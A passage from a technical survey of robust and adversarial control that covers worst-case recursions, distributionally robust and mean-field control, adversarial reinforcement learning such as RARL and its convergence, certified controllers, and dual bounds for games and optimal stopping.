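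For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7, and nobody knows which. A game tosses it twice and pays 1 if the first toss is heads and 1 if the second is tails. The expected total is $0.3+0.7=1$ with either coin. The recursion uses the worst coin for each toss, which is the 0.3 coin for the first and the 0.7 coin for the second, so it gives a value of $0.3+0.3=0.6$. A controller relying on that value would take a certain 0.8 over playing, although playing is worth 1 whichever coin is real. The recursion still gives a valid lower bound, but the bound is low because the adversary can switch coins between tosses.

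Linked probabilities can also make memory useful. Suppose the controller watches the first toss and must then call the second. If it ignores the first result, the best success rate it can guarantee is 0.5, by calling at random. If it repeats the first result, it succeeds with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$ under either coin. An equation in the current state alone does not capture this gain, because it leaves out the first toss, which is evidence about the coin.

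A designer can accept the extra caution of a rectangular set, or expand the state to include whatever links the dates. Hansen and colleagues expand the state to handle a limit on total entropy. Such a limit doesn't give a rectangular set, because entropy used today is unavailable tomorrow, but the backward calculation works once the remaining entropy becomes a state variable. Penalizing entropy instead of limiting it makes this variable unnecessary.

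### What the adversary sees

Distributionally robust stochastic control applies these ideas to the set-up used throughout, where the function $f$ that moves the system is known but the noise distribution is uncertain. *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two adversaries. Both know the history and the current state, but only one sees the controller's current action before choosing the noise distribution.

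With a discount factor $\alpha<1$ and no final date, the value against the adversary that sees the action satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\alpha\min_{\psi\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi}\big[V(f(s,a,\xi))\big]\Big\}.$$

Against the other adversary, the controller chooses a probability distribution $\varphi$ over actions, and the adversary must pick one noise distribution for all of them:

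$$V(s)=\max_\varphi\min_{\psi\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\varphi,\;\xi\sim\psi}\big[r(s,a)+\alpha V(f(s,a,\xi))\big].$$

In a simple example, a controller calls one toss of a coin, and an adversary sets the chance of heads anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. An adversary that hears the call first can hold the controller's chance of success to 0.3, even if the controller randomises its call. If the adversary must set the coin without hearing the call, the controller can call heads half the time and succeed with probability 0.5. Wang and colleagues note that the robust MDP literature models the second adversary with a weaker condition, S-rectangularity, under which its choices are separate across states but may be linked across the actions in one state.

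The right adversary depends on where the uncertainty comes from. For portfolio management, Wang and colleagues suggest an adversary that sees the action, because markets may react to a trade. They also give the example of a workshop that sets its service rate while jobs arrive at uncertain intervals. Customers don't time their arrivals in response to the service rate, so an adversary that could respond to it would make the policy needlessly cautious.

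Shapiro and Li study when the order of moves can be swapped. Their controller minimises costs, and it moves simultaneously with the adversary at each date. If the controller may randomise and the ambiguity sets are convex, min-max equals max-min at every date and a saddle point exists. The proof also assumes compact action and noise sets, continuous costs and dynamics, and ambiguity sets that change continuously with past noise. The action sets and dynamics need not be convex. The coin example shows why the ambiguity set must be convex. With the full range of coins, an adversary that has to reveal its choice first can pick a fair coin and hold the controller's probability of success to 0.5. If only the 0.3 and 0.7 coins are available, revealing the choice lets the controller succeed with probability 0.7.

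A manager who has to justify each order may not want a policy that acts at random. Shapiro and Li prove that, under the same assumptions, a non-random optimal policy exists exactly when the one-step problem has a saddle point in non-random actions at every date and state. Convex costs with linear dynamics are enough, because a random mixture of actions never has a lower expected cost than its average action. Their inventory example is convex, so randomising is unnecessary.

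### How much data a robust value needs

In practice, the designer has $n$ recorded values of the noise and builds the ambiguity set around their distribution. In a 2025 conference paper, Wang and colleagues study how close the resulting robust value is to the value that unlimited data would give. They use two kinds of ambiguity set. A Wasserstein set limits how far the adversary may move probability, counting both the amount and the distance, so it can include outcomes that never occurred in the data. A divergence set lets the adversary only reweight outcomes that the central distribution already allows. Its parameter $k>1$ controls how strongly it restricts large increases in an outcome's probability.

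With a Wasserstein set, the largest error over all states shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. For divergence sets the rate is

$$n^{-1/\max(k',\,2)},\qquad k'=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

apart from a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. This is again $n^{-1/2}$ if $k\ge2$, but slower for smaller $k$. At $k=1.25$ it is $n^{-1/5}$, and halving the error takes 32 times as much data. A low $k$ lets the adversary put a lot of weight on rare outcomes, which a sample may hardly contain.

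The same rates apply to both adversaries, although the results for the one that cannot see the action assume finitely many actions. Wang and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds for Wasserstein sets with power-type transport costs and for divergence sets, so no estimator can have a better worst-case rate for these sets, even if the noise takes only two values and the goal is to estimate the value function at a single state.

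These rates don't depend on the number of state variables, though the dimensions of the state and action enter the Wasserstein bound for an adversary that sees the action, only through a square root. That bound grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\alpha)$, and is inversely proportional to the size of the ambiguity set. The results require bounded states and a known $f$. They cover only estimation, not how to solve the robust Bellman equation over a continuous state space.

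The designer also can't determine how large the ambiguity set should be by collecting more data. The estimate converges to the robust value for the chosen size, whether or not the set contains the conditions the policy will face. From recorded noise, the designer can estimate how uncertain the estimate of past conditions is, but not how much future conditions will differ from past ones.

### Large populations

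Two papers from 2026 extend the approach to mean-field control, which describes a very large population of cooperating agents by the distribution of their states instead of tracking each agent. In *Robust Q-learning for mean-field control under Wasserstein uncertainty in common noise*, Laurière, Neufeld and Park (2026) consider shocks that hit all agents at once, such as a fall in market liquidity. The adversary picks the distribution of these shocks from a Wasserstein set around a reference distribution $\mu_0$.

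A search over all distributions in the set would be hopeless, but duality reduces it to a search for one number. If moving probability from $\xi$ to $y$ costs $c(\xi,y)$ per unit and the adversary's budget is $\delta$, the worst expected value of a function $v$ is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu_0}\Big[\min_y\big\{v(y)+\lambda\,c(\xi,y)\big\}\Big]-\lambda\delta\Big\}.$$

As in the H-infinity game, a penalty on disturbances, here weighted by $\lambda$, replaces the budget. The expectation is over the reference distribution only, so samples from that distribution are enough for training.

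Laurière and colleagues combine this formula with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from sampled transitions. Here a state is a whole population distribution and an action is a rule for all agents, so they round both to a finite grid. They prove that the algorithm converges to the robust value, up to rounding error, and bound the number of iterations it needs. The agents' own state and action sets must be finite, and future rewards must be discounted strongly enough relative to how sensitive the dynamics are. In their experiments on systemic risk and epidemics, a moderate amount of robustness could improve results when the assumed shock distribution was wrong.

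Delarue and Lavigne (2026), in *Robust mean field control*, study a continuous-time game in which nature reweights the possible outcomes, subject to an entropy penalty. They prove that the game has a unique solution if the dynamics are linear, the cost is convex in the planner's choices and concave in nature's, and the costs satisfy certain growth conditions.

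## Training a policy against a learned disturbance

A walking robot has no formula like the one for the scalar H-infinity game, because its motion is nonlinear and changes abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson et al., 2017) therefore trains a second neural network to find the most damaging disturbances.

Like H-infinity control, RARL treats modelling errors as extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like a force at the foot against the direction of motion. Pinto and colleagues hoped that a policy trained to withstand well-chosen forces would also work when the mass or friction differed from the simulation.

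### How RARL trains two networks

At each time step, both networks see the state and choose an action, and the simulator applies both actions. The controller receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. An ordinary RL algorithm trains the controller for some iterations with the adversary's network fixed, then trains the adversary with the controller's network fixed, and repeats. The fixed opponent is part of the environment for the network being trained. The algorithm needs only sampled states, actions and rewards, so unlike the direct method, it doesn't have to differentiate through the simulator.

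The designer decides where the adversary may push and how hard. In the Hopper task, which simulates a one-legged robot, the adversary pushes on the foot. In HalfCheetah, which simulates a two-legged robot, it pushes on the torso and both feet. RARL reduces to ordinary training if the adversary can apply no force, while an adversary that is too strong can always prevent the controller from doing the task.

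Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points, with and without an adversary. The table shows the average reward of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Task | Trained without an adversary | Trained with RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
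| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 |

RARL's best policy was 7% to 8% better on two tasks and about 1% worse on two others. Averaged over 50 runs, RARL did better on all four of the harder tasks. The main test changed the robot's mass or the friction after training. Policies trained with RARL generally kept more of their reward under these changes, and did better for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

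The adversary also found some non-obvious attacks. When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the pole would fall unless the cart sped up further.

The comparison policies trained without any disturbance, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a learned adversary from the benefit of being disturbed during training, which random forces might also provide.

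### Letting the adversary change the action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the controller's action, so nobody has to choose where the forces apply. They propose two versions. If the controller picks $a$ and the adversary picks $\bar a$, the system carries out

$$\begin{aligned}\text{probabilistic:}\quad & a \text{ with probability } 1-\alpha,\ \ \bar a \text{ with probability } \alpha;\\ \text{noisy:}\quad & (1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a .\end{aligned}$$

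The probabilistic version represents sudden interruptions, such as a shove, while the noisy version represents a steady force, such as a robot's unexpected extra weight. In both, $\alpha$ sets the adversary's strength.

The two games have different solutions. Let $q(s,a)$ be the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of the next state. In the probabilistic version, the value of a step is $(1-\alpha)q(s,a)+\alpha q(s,\bar a)$. Each player controls a separate term, so the order of moves doesn't matter and the controller doesn't need to randomise. In the noisy version, a single $q$ term depends on both actions, and randomising can help the controller.

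For example, suppose there is a single decision, both actions lie between $-1$ and $1$, the reward is the square of the action carried out, and $\alpha=\tfrac12$. In the probabilistic version, the controller picks 1, the adversary picks 0, and the average reward is 0.5. In the noisy version, an adversary that knows $a$ picks $-a$ and reduces the reward to zero. If the controller instead picks $1$ or $-1$ by a fair coin toss that the adversary can't see, the average reward is $(1+\bar a^2)/4$, which is at least 0.25.

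Tessler and colleagues prove convergence for the probabilistic version with finitely many states. In each round, the controller computes its exact best response to the current adversary, and the adversary then moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its most damaging one-step response. With discount factor $\gamma$, each round multiplies the largest error in the value by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 0.99 for a full step and 0.999 for $\eta=0.1$. The proof requires exact calculations, so it doesn't cover the neural networks in their robot experiments. Those networks still produced robust policies, and training against the adversary improved performance even when nothing interfered with the actions.

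### How alternating updates can fail

Pinto and colleagues alternate the two updates "until convergence" but don't prove that they converge. The linear-quadratic game is a good test because its exact solution is known. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) found that alternation can fail in this game even with exact gradients.

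With the sign of the disturbance reversed for convenience, their example is

$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t+0.15w_t,\qquad J=\sum_t\big(x_t^2+u_t^2-2.0736\,w_t^2\big).$$

The controller minimises $J$ and the adversary maximises it. If the controller uses $u=kx$ and the adversary uses $w=\ell x$, each step multiplies the state by $c=2.7-0.45k+0.15\ell$. As long as $|c|<1$, the total cost from a starting state of 1 is

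$$J(k,\ell)=\frac{1+k^2-2.0736\,\ell^2}{1-c^2}.$$

The saddle point is at $k\approx5.50$ and $\ell\approx0.88$, with a cost of about 34.

Suppose training starts at $k=4.6$ with no disturbance. Then $c=0.63$, so the system is stable. The adversary improves $\ell$ while $k$ stays fixed. The cost rises from 37 at $\ell=0$ to 51 at $\ell=1$, 103 at $\ell=2$ and 513 at $\ell=2.4$. It grows without bound as $\ell$ approaches 2.47, where $c$ reaches 1, so the adversary has no best response. Zhang, Hu and Başar found that the adversary's updates led straight to instability even with a step size of $10^{-10}$. Once the system is unstable, the cost is no longer well defined and training can't continue.

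The starting policy must therefore be robustly stable, meaning that when the state starts at zero, no disturbance can cause a cost as large as the adversary's penalty for it. In this example, any $k$ from 3.78 to 8.22 stabilises the undisturbed system, but the policy is robustly stable only for $k$ between about 4.95 and 6.66.

A robustly stable start is still not enough. The adversary does have a best response to $k=6.6$, which is $\ell=-2.56$. If this stays fixed while the controller improves $k$, the cost at each step is $(k^2-12.6)\,x^2$. This is negative for $k$ below about 3.55, because the adversary's penalty exceeds the controller's costs. The controller then gains by letting the state stay large, since the penalty grows with the state. The total cost falls from 54 at $k=6.6$ to 12 at $k=5$ and $-54$ at $k=3$, and it decreases without bound as $k$ approaches 2.92, where the system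 becomes unstable.

### Updates that converge in linear games

To avoid both failures, Zhang, Hu and Başar propose a double-loop algorithm. An inner loop finds the adversary's best response to the current policy, starting from a stabilising rule such as no disturbance. The controller then takes one small step, and the inner loop finds the best response again. The controller never takes many steps against an outdated adversary, so it cannot exploit the payments as in the example.

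The steps use the natural gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to account for the states the system visits. If the starting policy is robustly stable and the step size is below an explicit limit, every later policy is also robustly stable. The adversary's problem then always has a finite solution, and the controller's policy converges to the saddle point at a rate of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of steps. The inner loop converges faster because its error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step.

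Schedules that need less computation have no such proof. In simulations that started from a robustly stable policy, alternating single steps and updating both players simultaneously worked well, but some schedules with several adversary steps per round failed to converge.

A designer who has only a stabilising policy can first reduce its H-infinity norm until the policy is robustly stable. Zhang, Hu and Başar did this by gradient descent from $k=4.6$, and alternating single steps then quickly reached the saddle point. Reducing the norm requires computing it or estimating it from data, so adversarial training here relies on a conventional robust-control calculation.

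*Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) gave the first proof of global convergence for these games. The cost is not convex in the controller's rule or concave in the adversary's, but every stationary point is still a saddle point. The paper's nested gradient methods project the adversary's rule onto a set in which the state cost always exceeds the adversary's penalty, which keeps the controller's total cost from becoming negative. The saddle point must be in this set, but in the example above it is not, because the adversary's penalty at the saddle point is about $1.62x^2$ per step while the state cost is only $x^2$.

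*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) removes both this requirement and the projection. One player, the leader, updates its policy gradually, and the other computes its best response to each update. If the leader uses natural gradients, the method converges globally at a sublinear rate. With a quasi-Newton update, which also uses curvature information, convergence is quadratic, so near the solution the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. Either player can lead if the starting point is suitable.

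These results assume exact gradients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, gave the first proof that a finite number of simulated runs is enough for games with a finite horizon. Estimated gradients are risky here because the worst-case cost can stay moderate until just before it becomes infinite. In ordinary linear-quadratic control, the cost rises to infinity as a policy approaches instability, which keeps gradient descent in the safe region. In the example above, the worst-case cost rises only from 34 to about 48 as $k$ falls from 5.50 to 4.95, and just below that it is infinite, so a noisy step could easily cross the boundary. The proof shows that their updates stay far enough from the boundary to tolerate sampling errors.

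*An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) studies games with unknown dynamics. Its algorithm fits a model by least squares as data arrive, then computes the saddle point for a model within the range of statistical uncertainty. The paper shows that the algorithm converges by bounding its regret, the total loss from not knowing the dynamics at the start. The proof assumes that the data continue to cover every direction of the system, and the paper lists relaxing this assumption as future work.

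### Ways to restrain the adversary

Neural-network training rarely solves the adversary's problem exactly, so most practical fixes limit what the adversary can do or gain. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) explain that RARL's adversary can learn faster than the controller and produce excessive disturbances that destabilise training. Some earlier methods add a dissipation constraint, which limits the accumulated cost to a multiple of the disturbance energy, much like the H-infinity inequality. Lee and Lee note that the constraint requires extra tuning and computation.

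Their own method, CoDRA, has the adversary maximise a ratio instead of the cost. If $C$ is the discounted cost and $E$ the discounted disturbance energy, the adversary follows the gradient of $\log(C/E)$ with respect to its weights $\phi$:

$$\frac{\nabla_\phi C}{C}-\frac{\nabla_\phi E}{E}.$$

A larger disturbance increases the adversary's ratio of cost to disturbance energy only if it raises the cost by a greater percentage than the energy. If the task has a positive cost even without a disturbance, the ratio as written grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks to zero, so the adversary would do best by barely acting. In practice, Lee and Lee add 1 to the size of each denominator for numerical stability, which also weakens this incentive when disturbances are small. They point out that their ratio gives no formal H-infinity guarantee, because it measures the damage from one trained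 adversary, which may not be the worst possible.

Another approach changes the controller's update. In a Stackelberg game, a leader chooses first and allows for the follower's reply. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the adversary's reply to controller weights $\theta$, the full gradient of the controller's reward $J$ is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{\partial\phi^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}.$$

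Alternating updates ignore the last term. This is harmless if the adversary has fully minimised $J$, because $\partial J/\partial\phi$ is then zero, as in ADRL's envelope argument. The term matters when the adversary is only partly trained or has an objective other than minimising $J$. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) combines Stackelberg updates with an adversary whose regularisation adapts during training, so the controller faces gradually harder conditions. It outperformed robust and non-robust baselines on two tasks.

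### Several adversaries and random simulators

Training against a single adversary can also make a policy rely on that adversary's disturbance, and better updates may not fix this. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot walking east in wind from the north or south. If the adversary always makes the wind blow from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train the policy against several adversaries and draw one at random for each simulated run.

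They found that policies trained against one adversary scored well against it but very poorly against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against three adversaries did well against both their own and those from other runs. Vinitsky and colleagues then compared these methods with domain randomisation, which uses no adversary and trains the policy in simulators with randomly chosen mass and friction. The table shows average rewards over ten training runs. "Grid" means a range of overall mass and friction values, and "held-out" means new combinations in which friction differs between body parts.

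| Test | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, grid | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah, grid | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, grid | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
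| Ant, held-out | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Three adversaries beat one in every row, though only slightly on Ant. On the grids, a single adversary was hardly better than none, and on Hopper it was worse. This differs from Pinto and colleagues' results, perhaps because they hand-picked where the adversary could push.

Domain randomisation did best on Hopper and Ant, although it had the advantage of training on the same ranges as the grid test. On HalfCheetah, it did much worse than no robustness training. Friction there ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times its usual value, and the policy learned to do well at low friction, which lowered its average performance. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation was the most robust method on HalfCheetah too. Its main weakness in this study was therefore its sensitivity to the chosen range, which did not affect the adversarial methods.

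Later comparisons are also mixed. In Lee and Lee's tests on a double pendulum, CoDRA had a lower cost than every other method, including domain randomisation, at every force level, even one beyond the training range. It was also best for eight of nine mass combinations, although its adversary had only applied forces. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021), which also tested plain random noise, found that simple linear adversaries can outperform more elaborate ones that use the gradients of the controller's network.

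Domain randomisation has worked on real robots. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that it let an object detector trained only on synthetic images locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm, and that an automatic version, which widens the randomisation ranges as the policy improves, worked on a physical Rubik's Cube. Pinto and colleagues and Vinitsky and colleagues tested their adversarial methods only in simulation. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), domain randomisation reduces every kind of mismatch between simulator and reality, and adversarial training reduces mismatches in actuation, perception and dynamics. The two methods can be combined, for example by letting an adversary choose the simulator's settings.

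### Convergence beyond linear systems

The linear-quadratic game is unusual because every stationary point is a solution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note that constrained min-max problems that are neither convex for one player nor concave for the other are, in general, computationally hard for first-order methods. Proofs for other games therefore need some other structure.

*Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (October 2026) proves that a method that treats both players alike has global linear convergence in discounted games. In each round, the method evaluates the current pair of policies and then solves a regularised matrix game, reducing the regularisation over time. A matrix game lists the payoff for every pair of actions, so the method doesn't directly apply to continuous forces and neural-network policies.

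Other recent work is closer to practice but has weaker guarantees. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RARL's training as often unstable and replaces its updates with a method that keeps successive policies close together. Under suitable assumptions, the average of the policies produced during training converges to a saddle point, but the last policy may not be near it. The convergence argument in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) assumes that each round solves the adversary's problem exactly and improves the driving policy exactly.

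Some convergence arguments for robust Markov decision processes use subgradient dominance, which means that a policy far from the optimum always has a steep direction of improvement. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) presents counterexamples, hardness results, and sufficient conditions for this property. There still appears to be no proof that RARL converges with ordinary neural networks on a nonlinear system.

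### Certificates for trained policies

One can also check a policy after training, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on whether training converged. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller together with a storage function $V$, which is never negative and is zero at the target state. At every step, they require

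$$V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)\le\gamma^2\|d_t\|^2-\|e_t\|^2,$$

where $d_t$ is the disturbance and $e_t$ is the output that should stay small. Adding this up over time gives the same kind of guarantee as the H-infinity inequality. It must hold for every state in a region, every disturbance up to a fixed size and every model error in a stated class, and the state must never leave the region.

The adversary searches for a single combination of state, disturbance and model error that violates these conditions, and training adjusts the controller and $V$ to remove the violation. Because the search can miss violations, a verification program then divides the region into boxes and computes guaranteed bounds for each one. In two numerical examples, the certified regions were up to 78 times larger than those from a comparison method that Junnarkar and colleagues derived using linear matrix inequalities. If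 training goes badly, the certified region may be small or empty, but any certificate obtained is still valid for the stated model and errors.

Other certificates cover errors in what the controller observes, while the system itself behaves as expected. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, September 2026) extends earlier certificates for average reward to risk-averse objectives. The adversary adds an error $\delta_t$ to each observation and has a fixed budget for the whole run, which is $\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2\le\epsilon^2$ when errors are measured by Euclidean distance.

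The controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its observations. An error of $\delta_t$ then only shifts the mean of a noisy observation, so the relative entropy between the shifted and unshifted distributions is $\|\delta_t\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Over a whole run, the total is at most $\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2$. The certificate can therefore cover every distribution within a suitable divergence limit instead of every possible series of errors. This larger set makes the problem convex, and its dual gives a computable lower bound on performance. Enlarging the set can only lower the bound, so the bound remains valid but may be pessimistic.

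In experiments on standard control tasks and a machine replacement problem, risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, especially for large error budgets. This fits the link between risk aversion and robustness described earlier. But too much risk aversion made the policies overly conservative and lowered the bounds. The certificates apply only to the policy with added noise, and they don't cover errors in the dynamics, such as a wrong mass or an unexpected force.

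## Whether either game makes a policy robust to a wrong model

Chen and colleagues present ADRL as a potentially "robust computational framework", but they use "robust" in a different sense from control theorists describing H-infinity policies. To control theorists, a robust policy still works acceptably when the nominal model is wrong. For a trained policy, robustness can also mean resistance to overlearning. A numerical method is robust if it gives reliable results despite sampling noise and rough approximations.

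ADRL's claim is about computation. Its training and test paths come from the same price model with the same noise, so the experiment contains no model error. Its bounds did expose the direct method's overlearning, but Chen and colleagues leave to future work whether the penalties also prevent it.

*From optimal martingales to randomized dual optimal stopping* (Belomestny and Schoenmakers, 2021) gives a precise example of numerical robustness. In optimal stopping the penalty is a martingale, and many martingales give an exact bound. Weakly optimal ones are right only on average, like $c=0.8$ in the coin bet, while surely optimal ones give the same answer on every path, like $c=1$. The paper shows that the martingale built from the true value function is, in a certain sense, the surely optimal one most robust to random perturbations. Its algorithm uses randomisation to find a martingale close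 to that one, which gives upper bounds with low variance, though the bounds are still for the nominal model.

### A certified bet that loses money

A primal-dual gap of zero gives no information about a policy's robustness to model error. In the coin bet, the penalty game certifies a stake of 1 as optimal, with a value of 0.2 and no gap. But if a disturbance adversary can lower the chance of winning to 0.35, the robust stake and value are both 0. The certified policy loses 0.1 per toss on the worst coin.

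Recomputing the bound on real tosses would not reveal the problem either. With the ideal penalty $ax$, the bound is 0.2 whichever way the coin lands, so real tosses of the 0.35 coin would give 0.2 every time. Low variance normally indicates a good penalty, but here it makes the error harder to detect.

On this coin, 0.2 is still an upper bound, since the true optimal value is 0. An error in the other direction makes the bound fail. If the chance of winning is really 0.65, a stake of 1 earns 0.5 on average, which is above the bound of 0.2. The penalty then lowers the average payoff of an agent without foresight by $0.3a$, so the penalty is no longer feasible.

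Running the policy on real tosses does reveal the error, because the average reward is $-0.1$ instead of 0.2. This difference reaches two standard errors after about 40 tosses.

The disturbance game protects the agent only if its range includes the real coin. An agent who allowed only for chances down to 0.45 would also stake 1 and lose the same 0.1 per toss on the 0.35 coin.

### The two games compared

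| | Penalty adversary | Disturbance adversary |
|---|---|---|
| What it chooses | A charge for every combination of actions and noise | Forces, noise distributions or transition probabilities |
| What limits it | The charge must average zero or less under every non-anticipative policy | An ambiguity set, or a price on disturbances |
| What the controller sees | The penalty and the whole noise path | Usually only past and present states |
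| What the solution gives | An upper bound on the optimal value in the nominal model; its generating function also suggests a policy | A policy, and a lower bound on its average reward under every model in the set |
| If the adversary is too weak | The bound is loose but valid | The guarantee leaves out errors that may occur |
| If the adversary is too strong | The penalty is not feasible, and the supposed bound may be too low | The policy is too cautious, or the game has no finite value |

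Poor training also has opposite consequences in the two games. Both adversaries try to minimise the controller's reward, so one that stops short of the minimum leaves that reward too high. This is safe for the penalty adversary, because any value above $V^*$ is still a valid upper bound. A weak disturbance adversary, however, makes the policy's worst case look better than it is. RARL's trained adversary can find a weakness in a policy, but its failure to find one does not guarantee that the policy is robust.

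The two games are nevertheless closely related, since both penalise breaking a constraint. In the penalty game, the adversary sets the penalty on the controller's use of foresight, whereas in the H-infinity game the designer sets the penalty $\gamma^2$ on the adversary's disturbances. The methods overlap too. *A Convex Information Relaxation for Constrained Decentralized Control Design Problems* (2017) starts with an information relaxation for several controllers with different information. It then uses a technique from robust optimisation, putting multipliers on some of the constraints and requiring these multipliers to be affine functions of the disturbances. The result is a finite convex problem whose value is a lower bound on cost.

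### Combining the two adversaries

A dual bound can also apply to the robust problem. Suppose the controller wants the best worst case over a set of models $\mathcal M$. Pick any one model $m$ in the set, and any penalty $z$ that is feasible under that model. Then

$$\max_\pi\min_{m'\in\mathcal M}V^\pi_{m'}\;\le\;\max_\pi V^\pi_m\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_a\{G(a,\xi)-z(a,\xi)\}\Big].$$

The first inequality holds because the worst model is at least as bad as $m$, and the second holds by weak duality. So if the set contains the nominal model, the ordinary dual bound also limits what any robust policy can guarantee. This limit may be loose. In the coin bet, the bound is 0.2, while the robust value is 0.

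The bound becomes exact if the calculation uses the 0.35 coin. The mean of $x$ is then $-0.3$, so the ideal penalty is $a(x+0.3)$. The penalised reward is $-0.1a$ on every toss, so the best stake and the bound are both 0.

One could train both adversaries together, since both minimise the same quantity, but the resulting policy would still need a separate test. Suppose training settled on a coin with a 0.4 chance of winning. The bet is then worth nothing on average, so the bound is 0, which is the correct robust value. But every stake is optimal against this coin, including a stake of 1, which loses 0.1 on the 0.35 coin.

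*Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (Haugh and Wang, 2014) applies this reasoning to games in general, including control problems in which nature plays against the controller. Fixing the minimiser's strategy leaves an ordinary control problem for the maximiser. The optimal value of that problem is an upper bound on the value of the game. If the optimal value is too hard to compute, a dual bound can replace it. Similarly, fixing the maximiser's strategy and relaxing the minimiser's information gives a lower bound.

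With the policy fixed, nature has its own control problem, which is to minimise the controller's reward. A trained adversary is just one strategy for nature, so the controller's reward against it is an upper bound on the policy's worst-case reward. Letting nature see the future noise, with a penalty for using that information, gives a lower bound. A designer needs this lower bound to certify the policy against model errors.

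Haugh and Wang's first example is a two-period game in which the maximiser chooses a row of a payoff table and the minimiser chooses a column. The first choices affect which table comes next. The value of the game is 5. In the first period, the minimiser should play its two columns with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, but Haugh and Wang fixed these probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. The maximiser's best response then earns 5.6. With a penalty from a rough value function, 10,000 simulated paths gave a dual bound of 5.82, with a standard error of 0.02. The exact penalty gives 5.6 on every path. Of the 0.82 difference between the bound and the game's value, 0.6 therefore comes from the minimiser's poor strategy and about 0.22 from the inexact penalty.

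In their second example, a manufacturer dumps waste at one of ten sites every night, and an inspector checks one site. If both choose the same site, the inspector detects the dumping with a probability between 0.5 and 0.95, depending on how far each has moved since the previous night. Two detections in a row put the manufacturer out of business. The manufacturer tries to stay in business as long as possible, and the inspector tries to shorten this time.

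The length of the game depends on both players' actions, so it is hard to draw a complete noise path in advance. Haugh and Wang therefore simulate paths from a reference distribution that does not depend on the actions, then reweight the results. When both players chose sites uniformly at random, the bounds were 128.8 and 365.5. Two rounds of policy iteration improved both strategies and supplied a better value function for the penalties, and the bounds became very tight.

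Both games are small enough to solve exactly, so they show that the method works but not that it scales to large robust control problems. Haugh and Wang warn that adversarial versions can be considerably harder to bound. For one large queueing problem, a Lagrangian approximation gives good penalties, but it might fail if nature could choose arrival rates that depend on the queues' state.

### Dual bounds for stopping under model uncertainty

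Dual bounds for uncertain models are most developed for optimal stopping, but many of these results concern a different kind of worst case. *Optimal Stopping Under Model Uncertainty in a General Setting* (2023) distinguishes worst-case stopping, which maximises the lowest expected reward over the possible models, from best-case stopping, which maximises the highest. It uses "robust" only for worst-case stopping.

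*Robust Multiple Stopping* (Laeven, Schoenmakers and colleagues, 2020) solves the best-case form, which is the worst case for someone who has sold an option. The buyer exercises the option at the best time, and the seller fears the model in which this costs the most. For example, suppose someone must pay the agent's winnings in the coin bet, and the chance of winning is between 0.35 and 0.65. The highest expected payment is 0.5, whereas the agent can guarantee itself only 0.

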